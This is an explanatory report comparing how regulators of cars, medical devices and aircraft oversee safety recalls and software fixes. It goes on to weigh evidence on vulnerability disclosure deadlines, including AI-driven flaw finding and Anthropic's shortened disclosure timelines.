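In 2021 a remote update to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, led to a dispute with NHTSA. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must pay attention and be ready to take over. NHTSA asked whether Tesla would report the update as a recall or give a "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so". The agency reminded Tesla that manufacturers must start a recall when they find a safety defect.

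The website Teslarati argued in Tesla's defense that the company had made safe cars safer, not corrected a defect. The argument has some merit, because manufacturers would have a reason to stop making safety improvements if each one counted as an admission of a defect. But the same software can be an improvement or a repair, depending on whether the old version was unreasonably dangerous, and the manufacturer has an interest in calling it an improvement, as Fiat Chrysler had done with the Jeep. A recall brings a public notice, a count of the vehicles repaired and the possibility of an official check, while an ordinary update may bring none of these.

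NHTSA continued investigating Autopilot and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. After discussions with the agency (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles on 12 December 2023. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a remote update meant to improve those controls and make it clearer to drivers whether the system was on.

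Tesla's update reached vehicles much faster than the Jeep update did. Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 vehicles (89.7%) by 1 May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Fiat Chrysler had reached only 68.3% after six months. About two years after each recall, the share was 98.8% for Tesla (in January 2026) and 98.6% for Fiat Chrysler. Remote delivery seems to have shortened exposure by months, but it made almost no difference to the final share in these two recalls.

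In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Tesla's Autopilot update worked, citing 20 crashes involving vehicles that already had it. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested the cars with the camera obscured, it could not identify any difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

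Neither finding proves that the recall failed. Twenty crashes could mean that safety improved or worsened, depending on how far the cars had driven and how many crashes would have happened without the update. The test covered one condition, and the remedy may have helped in others. Still, the recall was supposed to address exactly the kind of driver who covers the camera.

NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without including them in the recall. It had asked a similar question in 2021. More than two years after opening the inquiry, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion or required a second remedy.

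Another Tesla recall that was repaired remotely had a clearer outcome. After drivers complained that their steering had become heavy or failed, NHTSA investigated, and in early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars for a software update that reduced electrical stress on a circuit board. NHTSA (2026) records that 99.8% of the cars had the remedy in the first quarterly report, and the agency closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Engineers can measure the voltage on a circuit board, but the Autopilot remedy had to change how inattentive people behave, which is harder to achieve and much harder to verify.

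### When Airbus raised the alarm itself

In November 2025 Airbus warned airlines that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls in its A320 family of aircraft. It reached this conclusion while investigating a flight on which an A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots. EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to correct the problem before the aircraft carried passengers again. For most of the aircraft, the correction was to return to an earlier version of the flight-control software.

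Airlines don't need reminders to comply with a grounding order, because they lose money every day an aircraft stays on the ground. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, had to persuade more than a million drivers to install an update when their cars ran normally without it.

Airbus acted much faster than Boeing had after the Lion Air crash, but its choice was easier because it could restore software that had already flown safely, while Boeing had to write and test a new version of MCAS. Airbus also couldn't have kept the problem quiet for long, because passengers had been hurt on the flight and accident investigators were already examining it.

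## What could regulators make manufacturers do?

EASA could keep the A320s on the ground until airlines changed the software. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to offer a free repair for a car that somebody has already bought, but it can't stop the owner from driving the car unrepaired. The FDA can order a device recall, but some patients may depend on the device, so the agency usually tries to persuade the maker first. All three rely heavily on the companies they regulate to tell them what has gone wrong.

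### From a complaint to a car recall

Anyone can report a suspected defect to NHTSA, online or by phone, even if they don't own the car. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) puts the total at more than 6,000 complaints a month. Carmakers' employees can report confidentially, and federal law bars their employers from punishing them for it.

NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) also requires manufacturers to send the agency early-warning data, most of it every quarter. The data includes counts of warranty claims and customer complaints, and details of deaths and injuries blamed on a defect. These reports might reveal a cluster of steering failures before the manufacturer admits to a fault. They are much less likely to reveal a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, because it produces no warranty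 claims or injuries.

An outsider can file a defect petition asking NHTSA to decide whether a defect exists. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, and it must publish its reasons for a denial.

Before opening an investigation, NHTSA's staff score the problem on a grid for severity and frequency. In the agency's published example, a fault that could kill without warning scores yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. Staff base frequency on reported incidents, so an attack that only researchers have carried out would seem to score yellow at most. But the grid is only an aid to judgement, and NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall without any confirmed attack on a driver.

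A formal investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA demands documents from the manufacturer. If the documents are inconclusive, the agency moves to an engineering analysis and can test the vehicles itself. When the evidence points to a defect and the manufacturer still hasn't acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. It can then formally decide that the defect exists and order the recall. The Department of Justice can sue a company that refuses.

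NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) separately requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of the decision that it is safety-related. The report must identify the vehicles, describe the risk, list the events that led to the decision and set out the repair. The manufacturer must send owners a letter within 60 days of the report, then report its progress for at least six quarters.

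The manufacturer normally makes that decision, so it has some control over when the five days begin. NHTSA's 2020 guide describes a stricter test, in which the five days begin when the company "knew or should have known" about the defect. But the agency may have to investigate to prove what a company should have known, and the five days will have passed long before it can do so.

*Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists the fines in force in August 2026. A company can owe up to $27,874 per violation, with each vehicle counted separately, up to a limit of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. About 5,000 cars are enough to reach that limit. For a recall as large as the Jeep's, the maximum fine is roughly $98 a car, which may be less than the repair would cost. Bad publicity or a block on sales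 could worry a large carmaker more than the fine.

### Medical devices and the 60-day bargain

A device maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and patients and researchers can report voluntarily. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must also report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting.

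Companies start most recalls themselves. The FDA ranks each recall by seriousness, follows its progress and can contact customers to check that the recall notice arrived. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it and to warn users. It can then order a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard.

The duty to report corrections created an awkward incentive for software. A company that repaired a security flaw might have to report a recall, while a company that left the flaw alone had no correction to report. In December 2016 the FDA tried to remove this penalty for honesty. Its guidance said that routine security updates would not normally need a report. For a flaw that posed an unacceptable risk to patients, the agency would not enforce the reporting rule if the maker met these conditions:

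- It knew of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it told customers how to protect themselves and what it planned to do.
- Within 60 days, it fixed the flaw, tested the change and made it available to users.
- It belonged to an information-sharing organisation, through which companies warn one another about security threats.

These conditions reward quick repairs and notice to users, which are parts of a genuine fix. They do less to encourage outside checking, because a company that meets them does not have to send the FDA the report that would help the agency check the repair. They also do little for products like Medtronic's older insulin pumps, which the company could not update.

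Congress gave the FDA more power over new medical devices in a law that took effect in March 2023. To get approval for a device that can connect to the internet, a company must now submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and be able to supply updates. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material. In June 2025, the agency revised its guidance on what it expects.

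This resembles the EPA's power over Volkswagen's new diesels, but the 2023 law doesn't cover devices already in use unless the maker applies to change them. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so the law will take a long time to cover most of the pumps and monitors on a typical ward.

### How aviation gets repairs and reports

Aircraft manufacturers must normally tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a failure caused a listed dangerous event, such as a fire or a loss of normal control. Airlines report mechanical problems separately. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. It usually asks for public comments first, but an emergency directive can take effect immediately.

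The FAA's directive sets out the work and the deadline, and airlines must keep records of the work for inspectors. They can propose another method if it would be equally safe, but the FAA has to approve it. The FAA therefore sets or approves the repair method in advance, whereas a carmaker generally chooses its own remedy.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, determines why an aircraft crashed. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. The NTSB can make recommendations but cannot order repairs. The department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days, but the FAA can reject them. The NTSB usually lets the manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, because few other people know the aircraft as well. The manufacturer can learn a lot this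 way, but it can also influence the investigation of its own product.

Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting mistakes and hazards. The FAA started one in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter to ask questions before they remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. They can also alert the FAA or a manufacturer to an urgent hazard.

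Filing a report gives limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but the reporter can avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they filed a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years.

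The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. The waiver also excludes conduct that shows a lack of competence or qualification. It binds only the FAA, so an employer could still discipline a mechanic who had reported a fault, and a manufacturer could still sue.

These reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because people choose whether to report and nobody verifies most of what they write.

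| | Cars | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone; manufacturers must | Anyone; manufacturers and hospitals must | Anyone; manufacturers and airlines must; aviation workers can report confidentially to NASA |
| Who decides that a fault exists | Usually the manufacturer; NHTSA can after an investigation | Usually the manufacturer; the FDA can order action | The FAA, often relying on the manufacturer's analysis |
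| Main deadlines | 5 working days to report a safety defect; 60 more days to notify owners | 30 days for most injury reports; 10 working days to report a correction | 24 hours for listed failures; each directive sets a deadline for the repair |
| Main sanctions | Fines, recall orders, lawsuits | Warning letters, seizures, recall orders, refusal of new products | Grounding, fines, loss of licences |
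| Who verifies the repair | The manufacturer reports completion; NHTSA can investigate | The manufacturer checks; the FDA can audit | The FAA approves the method; airlines keep records for inspectors |

### How well the powers work

Most car recalls happen without an order. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but counted only 88 formal investigations. The agency says manufacturers often agreed to a recall while the two sides were still discussing the evidence, and argues that this gets cars repaired sooner. Early agreement is plausible because a company has less reason to resist a recall that the regulator could order anyway. But these figures leave out any defect that a manufacturer managed to keep secret.

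Takata, which made airbags for many carmakers, pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2017 after falsifying test data from 2000 onwards, according to *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The airbags could spray metal fragments at people in the car, and by January 2023 they had killed 24 people in the United States and injured more than 400. Takata gave the false data to carmakers, so a carmaker could have passed wrong information to NHTSA in good faith.

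In August 2013, NHTSA received a consumer complaint indicating that the Takata recalls did not cover enough vehicles. The auditors found that the agency was slow to act on it, which may have delayed the recall of other cars.

A later audit by the same office, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), measured how long investigations took. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 investigations missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, when the target was 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, when the target was 365. The true averages were probably longer, because 11 of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors counted.

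Seven of the eight investigations the auditors sampled from 2021 were also late. Staff blamed the delays on heavy correspondence, manufacturers' requests for more time, and the effort of wording petition denials tactfully. One petitioner waited 695 days for a denial.

NHTSA fairly objected that a long investigation does not necessarily mean a late repair. A recall can begin while the investigation is still open, and the agency sometimes keeps a case open to supervise the manufacturer. But the auditors also found delays before any investigation began. They picked ten of the highest-priority problems, and more than eight months later NHTSA was still reviewing five of them. In another case, staff delayed the eventual recall by giving a manufacturer time to get more cars repaired under a service bulletin, without requiring it to warn owners.

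NHTSA has since revised its targets to eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The new targets may be more realistic, but the average investigation in the 2018–2019 sample would have missed them too. The target for a recall query is also eight months, and the query into Tesla's Autopilot update passed that long ago.

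The 2018 audit found even less checking after a recall began. NHTSA generally accepted the manufacturer's choice of remedy unless it had reason to doubt it. It did not verify the number of cars that companies said they had repaired, although it had the power to do so. Fiat Chrysler's figure of 98.6% for the Jeep recall comes from that period and is the company's own count. The auditors also estimated that about three-quarters of recall reports lacked the required information about risk.

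An audit found that the 24 categories in the early-warning data were so broad that manufacturers classified similar faults differently, according to National Law Review. NHTSA also failed to work out what the figures would look like without a defect, so it could not reliably distinguish signs of a defect from random variation. Congress ordered a review of the system in 2021, and NHTSA has since proposed changes to what manufacturers must report.

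More legal authority would not solve most of these problems. In 2011, the GAO compared NHTSA with several American and foreign agencies and found that their powers over recalls were generally similar. The GAO recommended that NHTSA study its recall data for patterns and good practice, but NHTSA had not satisfied that recommendation seven years later.

The evidence on medical devices is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Public advisories about device vulnerabilities became much more common after the FDA's 2016 guidance. Companies may have become more willing to admit flaws, as the FDA intended. But the copyright exemption for research on medical devices took effect two months before the guidance, so researchers may also have found more flaws. An advisory also does not mean that anyone repaired the device, since the only advice may be for hospitals to put it behind a firewall.

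A better test would be how many companies met the 60-day deadline. There seems to be no public count, partly because companies that meet it don't have to file the report needed to count them.

### When the manufacturer does the certifying

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing pays these employees, but they check designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf. One of them agreed in 2017 that Boeing could wait until 2020 to fix the missing AOA DISAGREE message. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that several others had known about the 2012 simulator test of MCAS but had not told the FAA.

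Delegation has practical advantages. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than government inspectors could, and they can spot problems while the design is still easy to change. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

The arrangement depends on employees who are willing to delay their own company's product. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of those doing this work said they perceived undue pressure. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but it may have changed some.

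The House committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In one dispute, the specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a failing engine. Critics call such decisions regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can be hard to distinguish from dependence, in which a regulator accepts the manufacturer's judgement because it lacks its own test data. Hiring more engineers would help reduce dependence but would do little to stop managers from overruling their engineers.

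Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work.

The criminal case over MCAS had a less definite result. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, after the company reached a new agreement with prosecutors.

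The FAA has also started to return some certification work to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume on a limited basis, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. That could improve safety if the inspectors do move to the factory floor, because a final inspection cannot reveal every mistake made earlier.

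### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA reportedly had 554 employees in January 2026, about 30% fewer than its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). USAFacts puts the number at 545 in May 2026, lower than in 2012. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 6.8%, and Congress provided $23 million less than the administration had requested.

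The FAA was losing a smaller share of its staff. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reports that the FAA's workforce was falling from about 46,250 to 44,208. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees.

The cuts have not stopped NHTSA from opening cases. It opened or upgraded more than 30 investigations after January 2025, according to *Driving Into 2026*, a review by the law firm Foley & Lardner. From 2018 to 2021 it opened about 21 preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case. Opening an investigation takes much less work than finishing one, so the effect of the cuts may not appear for another year or two.

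Earlier staff increases had not led to more investigations, either. The main divisions that handle defects and recalls grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of new investigations stayed almost the same. The additional staff may have achieved more through informal talks with manufacturers, or the agency may have managed them badly. The 2023 audit gives some support to the second explanation, since it found missing records, poor supervision and several databases that did not work together.

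Audits like that one may become less common. In *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, Newhouse (2026) reports that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024.

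## Do deadlines and publicity make fixes faster?

Now that regulators have fewer staff, more depends on the pressure that finders can apply by publishing a flaw or setting a date to publish it. Fiat Chrysler repaired the Jeep faster than GM repaired OnStar, and publicity may be part of the reason, but two cases that differ in so many ways are not enough to tell. Software offers larger samples, because public databases record the dates of thousands of reports, publications and fixes.

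### Patching before and after publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared publicly known flaws with flaws known only to the vendor, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw, the average wait would be 100 days. Raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the wait to 40 days.

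The main weakness of this result is that the published flaws were not chosen at random. Some finders may publish because the patch is nearly ready, which makes publicity look more effective than it is. Others may publish because the vendor has ignored the report for months, which makes publicity look less effective. Finders may also keep the most dangerous flaws private, which would also make publicity look less effective because vendors tend to patch those flaws first.

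In one reanalysis, adjusting for other factors reversed the result. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots data for 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. Before any adjustment, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger then adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that private flaws took about 35% longer to patch.

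That conclusion seems to misread the model. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner, and the average effect of keeping a flaw private was positive. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors were also positive, which fits this reading because Arora and colleagues had linked both to faster patching. If this reading is right, vendors patched private flaws sooner on average even after the adjustments, although the effect reversed in 2003. The author also warned that the model fitted the data poorly, so it doesn't support the 2010 result and is only weak evidence against it.

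Both analyses measure what happens after publication, but a deadline is meant to get vendors to act before then. If a vendor hurries to patch a flaw because the finder will publish next month, the patch counts as a quick response to a private report. Secrecy could therefore look effective when the deadline was the reason for the quick patch.

### What publicity costs a company

Publicity can only put pressure on a vendor if it costs the vendor something. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) compared vendors' share returns around 147 announcements with the returns expected without them. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on average, and more if they had no patch ready. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, far more than most patches cost.

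However, Telang and Wattal found many of their vulnerability announcements in newspapers, which presumably left out thousands of flaws that investors never noticed. Their data also come from a time when such announcements were less routine.

Newer studies mostly measure how actual attacks affect share prices. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) covers 54 incidents that companies formally disclosed as material. Their shares returned an average of −3.07% over a seven-day window, but the standard deviation was 9.36 percentage points, so some companies probably gained. Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. They found no significant effect across the market after adjusting for the extra volatility around such news and the tendency of shares to move together.

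The two results are compatible if investors care mainly about the worst incidents. A flaw that nobody has exploited should usually matter less to them than an attack, so a researcher who hopes to put pressure on a vendor can't count on a large fall in its shares. St. Jude's shares fell 10% in a day but recovered most of the loss.

### Why a vendor waits

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues relate the timing of patches to vendors' costs in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*. A simple model of those costs explains why a sensible company might leave a known flaw unfixed.

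Suppose repairing a flaw now would cost a vendor $300,000 more than leaving it for the next major version. The vendor thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody will exploit or expose the flaw in the next three months, in which case it expects to lose $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of waiting is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, so the vendor waits. Three months later it makes the same calculation and waits again.

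If the finder now promises to publish in 90 days, and the vendor expects publication without a patch to cost it $1 million, waiting costs about $1.1 million, so the vendor makes the repair. Even a 20% chance of publication would add $200,000 to the expected cost of waiting, making it equal to the cost of the repair. If the finder has let several earlier deadlines pass without publishing, the vendor might put the chance below 20%.

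The vendor's calculation leaves out its customers' losses. If an attack would cost customers $50 million, a 2% chance of an attack gives them an expected loss of $1 million, more than three times the cost of the repair. A deadline makes the vendor act as though it bore some of that loss.

In the same example, a deadline stops working when meeting it would cost the vendor more than the bad publicity. If the finder allows only 30 days, the vendor may need to pull engineers off other projects and pay for overtime. If this cost an extra $800,000, the vendor would still repair the flaw in time, but at $1.5 million it would accept the bad publicity, and its customers would be using a product with a published flaw and no patch. A volunteer who maintains free software has no customers to lose and no engineers to reassign, so a shorter deadline may change only the publication date.

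### The record under a 120-day deadline

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys vulnerability reports from researchers, passes them to vendors, and allows 120 days for a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. For flaws that vendors had fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

This is roughly what the model predicts, since a vendor has good reason to finish by day 120 and much less reason to finish by day 40. But ZDI gave every vendor the same 120 days, so its data can't show how long the same repairs would have taken without a deadline. In a year with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixes still missed the deadline. The sample also excludes unfixed flaws, which makes vendors look quicker than they were.

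The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. The high median could be an early sign that vendors are struggling with the surge in new reports, or it could be chance.

Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser faster. The median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have described simpler flaws or arrived with better evidence, so the difference doesn't show that AI sped up the repairs. Chrome has a large security team and can send updates directly to users, which few products in the ZDI sample are likely to match.

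### More findings without slower repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 vulnerabilities per company per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

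Outside researchers had no access to Mythos, and they turned to other companies' software. Once the programme began, those who had previously studied only the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports about other companies' software rose to about 2.5 times the earlier level. Some of those extra reports must have gone to companies with fewer engineers to handle them.

Mosk also found that the share of the 13 companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, and later exploit 14 of 2,500, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. The extra disclosures did not seem to help attackers, but the result does not show that customers suffered fewer attacks.

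Anthropic did not choose the companies at random, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Mosk used other large companies outside China as a check, but only until Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The study measures when vendors released fixes, not when users installed them. It also does not test deadlines, because the companies were mostly looking for flaws in their own code. Still, it suggests that vendors with enough staff can handle far more findings without slowing down.

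### Why large batches remain unfixed

Anthropic has also been using its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and patches have fallen far behind reports. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures quoted in a message on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 across 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

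Lbath and colleagues collected the figures in the table. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated testing systems that predate today's AI models. The figures for these two systems include only fixes made within 90 days.

| Programme | How the reports reached developers | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports from researchers | 376 | 351 | 93% |
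| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Built into the developers' own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automated reports in bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | AI findings that an outside firm reviewed | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | AI findings sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Volume alone can't explain the low fix rates, because developers fixed 71% of the OSS-Fuzz reports, which outnumbered the reports in all the other rows combined. OSS-Fuzz runs as part of a project's normal testing, so its findings reach people who have already agreed to deal with them. A maintainer who receives an unexpected batch of reports first has to work out which are real, which matter and which are duplicates.

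Anthropic has said that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. It says it now agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings.

The 5% figure is probably less alarming than it looks, because many of the reports may have been recent. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic introduced in October that sends unreviewed AI reports to projects that opt in. A project that joined then would have had less than a month to fix bugs before the November count. Anthropic also counts only the patches it knows about, so it can miss fixes that some maintainers release without an advisory. But the reviewed reports had a fix rate of only 25%, and maintainers had trouble with bulk reports from syzbot long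 before AI wrote such reports.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Despite this backlog, Anthropic will soon give developers less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new periods, which apply to reports from 1 January 2027 of flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not in its own models.

| | Current policy | From January 2027 |
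|---|---:|---:|
| Publication of a serious flaw (high or critical severity) | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

The limit for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic will negotiate a longer period when a repair is unusually hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. The new limits do not apply to AI findings that nobody has reviewed.

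Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI can now help write fixes, and different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. If someone else will find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for 90 days mostly protects the vendor.

The second reason matters more if rediscovery is common. At the older estimate of 5.7% a year, a secret flaw has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days and a 0.5% chance within 30, so shortening the deadline would prevent very little. If the annual rate were 50%, the chances would be about 16% and 5.5%, and a shorter deadline would make much more sense. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery, but its announcement does not give a rate.

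The maintainers of Linux have begun to act on the same worry. They now ask people to treat a flaw found with AI as if it were already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. If attackers are finding more flaws while vendors are still working on repairs, the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure should rise. Attack records do not yet show this. Among flaws on a US government list, the share was 24 to 30% in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no upward trend. But the list reflects only known attacks, and the 2026 figures stop in mid-July, so a recent change might not appear.

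The evidence that fixes have become faster is weaker. Models can write patches, but ZDI's median fix time has not fallen. Even Chrome took more than 30 days to fix a typical outside report in 2026, though it may fix its most serious flaws sooner. Most vendors in the ZDI sample would need to fix flaws about three times as fast to meet a 30-day deadline.

Google is shortening its deadline more slowly. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Vendors will have almost a year at 60 days to find out whether they can fix flaws faster.

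### The case against shorter deadlines

The most serious objection is that a missed deadline exposes users. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Anthropic holds reports of serious flaws that have passed their 90-day limit, and it will publish them after giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already remained unfixed through a deadline three times as long as the new one.

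Telling users about an unpatched flaw can also protect them, because they can then switch off or isolate the affected program. But this helps a bank with a security team much more than a household with an old router.

Even a timely patch doesn't protect everyone immediately. Research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that half had the patch after 27 days if updates installed automatically and after 41 days if users had to act. Many machines could therefore still be vulnerable when Anthropic publishes full details 30 days after a patch. Withholding the details for longer would help only a little, since AI has already built working attacks from public patches within hours.

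Rushing might also produce bad patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a 7% failure rate for security fixes, but that figure cannot show whether deadlines make failures more common. AI-written patches could relieve some of the time pressure, although someone still has to check them. In one benchmark, an AI model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while trying to repair old ones.

Overloaded maintainers are the best-documented problem. A deadline is most useful against a company that has the engineers but would rather assign them to other work. For a project with two volunteers and 40 reports, a tested patch or some paid help is likely to achieve more. Anthropic offers suggested patches where possible and free access to its models for eligible maintainers, which should save them some work. A finder could also set deadlines based partly on the size of the backlog, so that 40 reports sent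 at once would not all be due on the same day.

### Naming AI companies

Gender Shades, a project on facial analysis, provides some older evidence about publicity and AI products. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) identified a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the results in 2018 with the companies' names. All three services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

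Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, using results from August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
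| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

An outside team measured substantial improvement at all three named companies, which is better evidence than a company's own announcement. In 2018 each of them also had a lower error rate than either of the two companies the first study left out. This fits the idea that public naming led the companies to fix their products.

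The comparison can't show that naming the companies caused their improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Those two might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The named companies might also have been preparing new versions already. Buolamwini and Gebru sent them the results before publication, so the private report may have mattered as much as the publicity.

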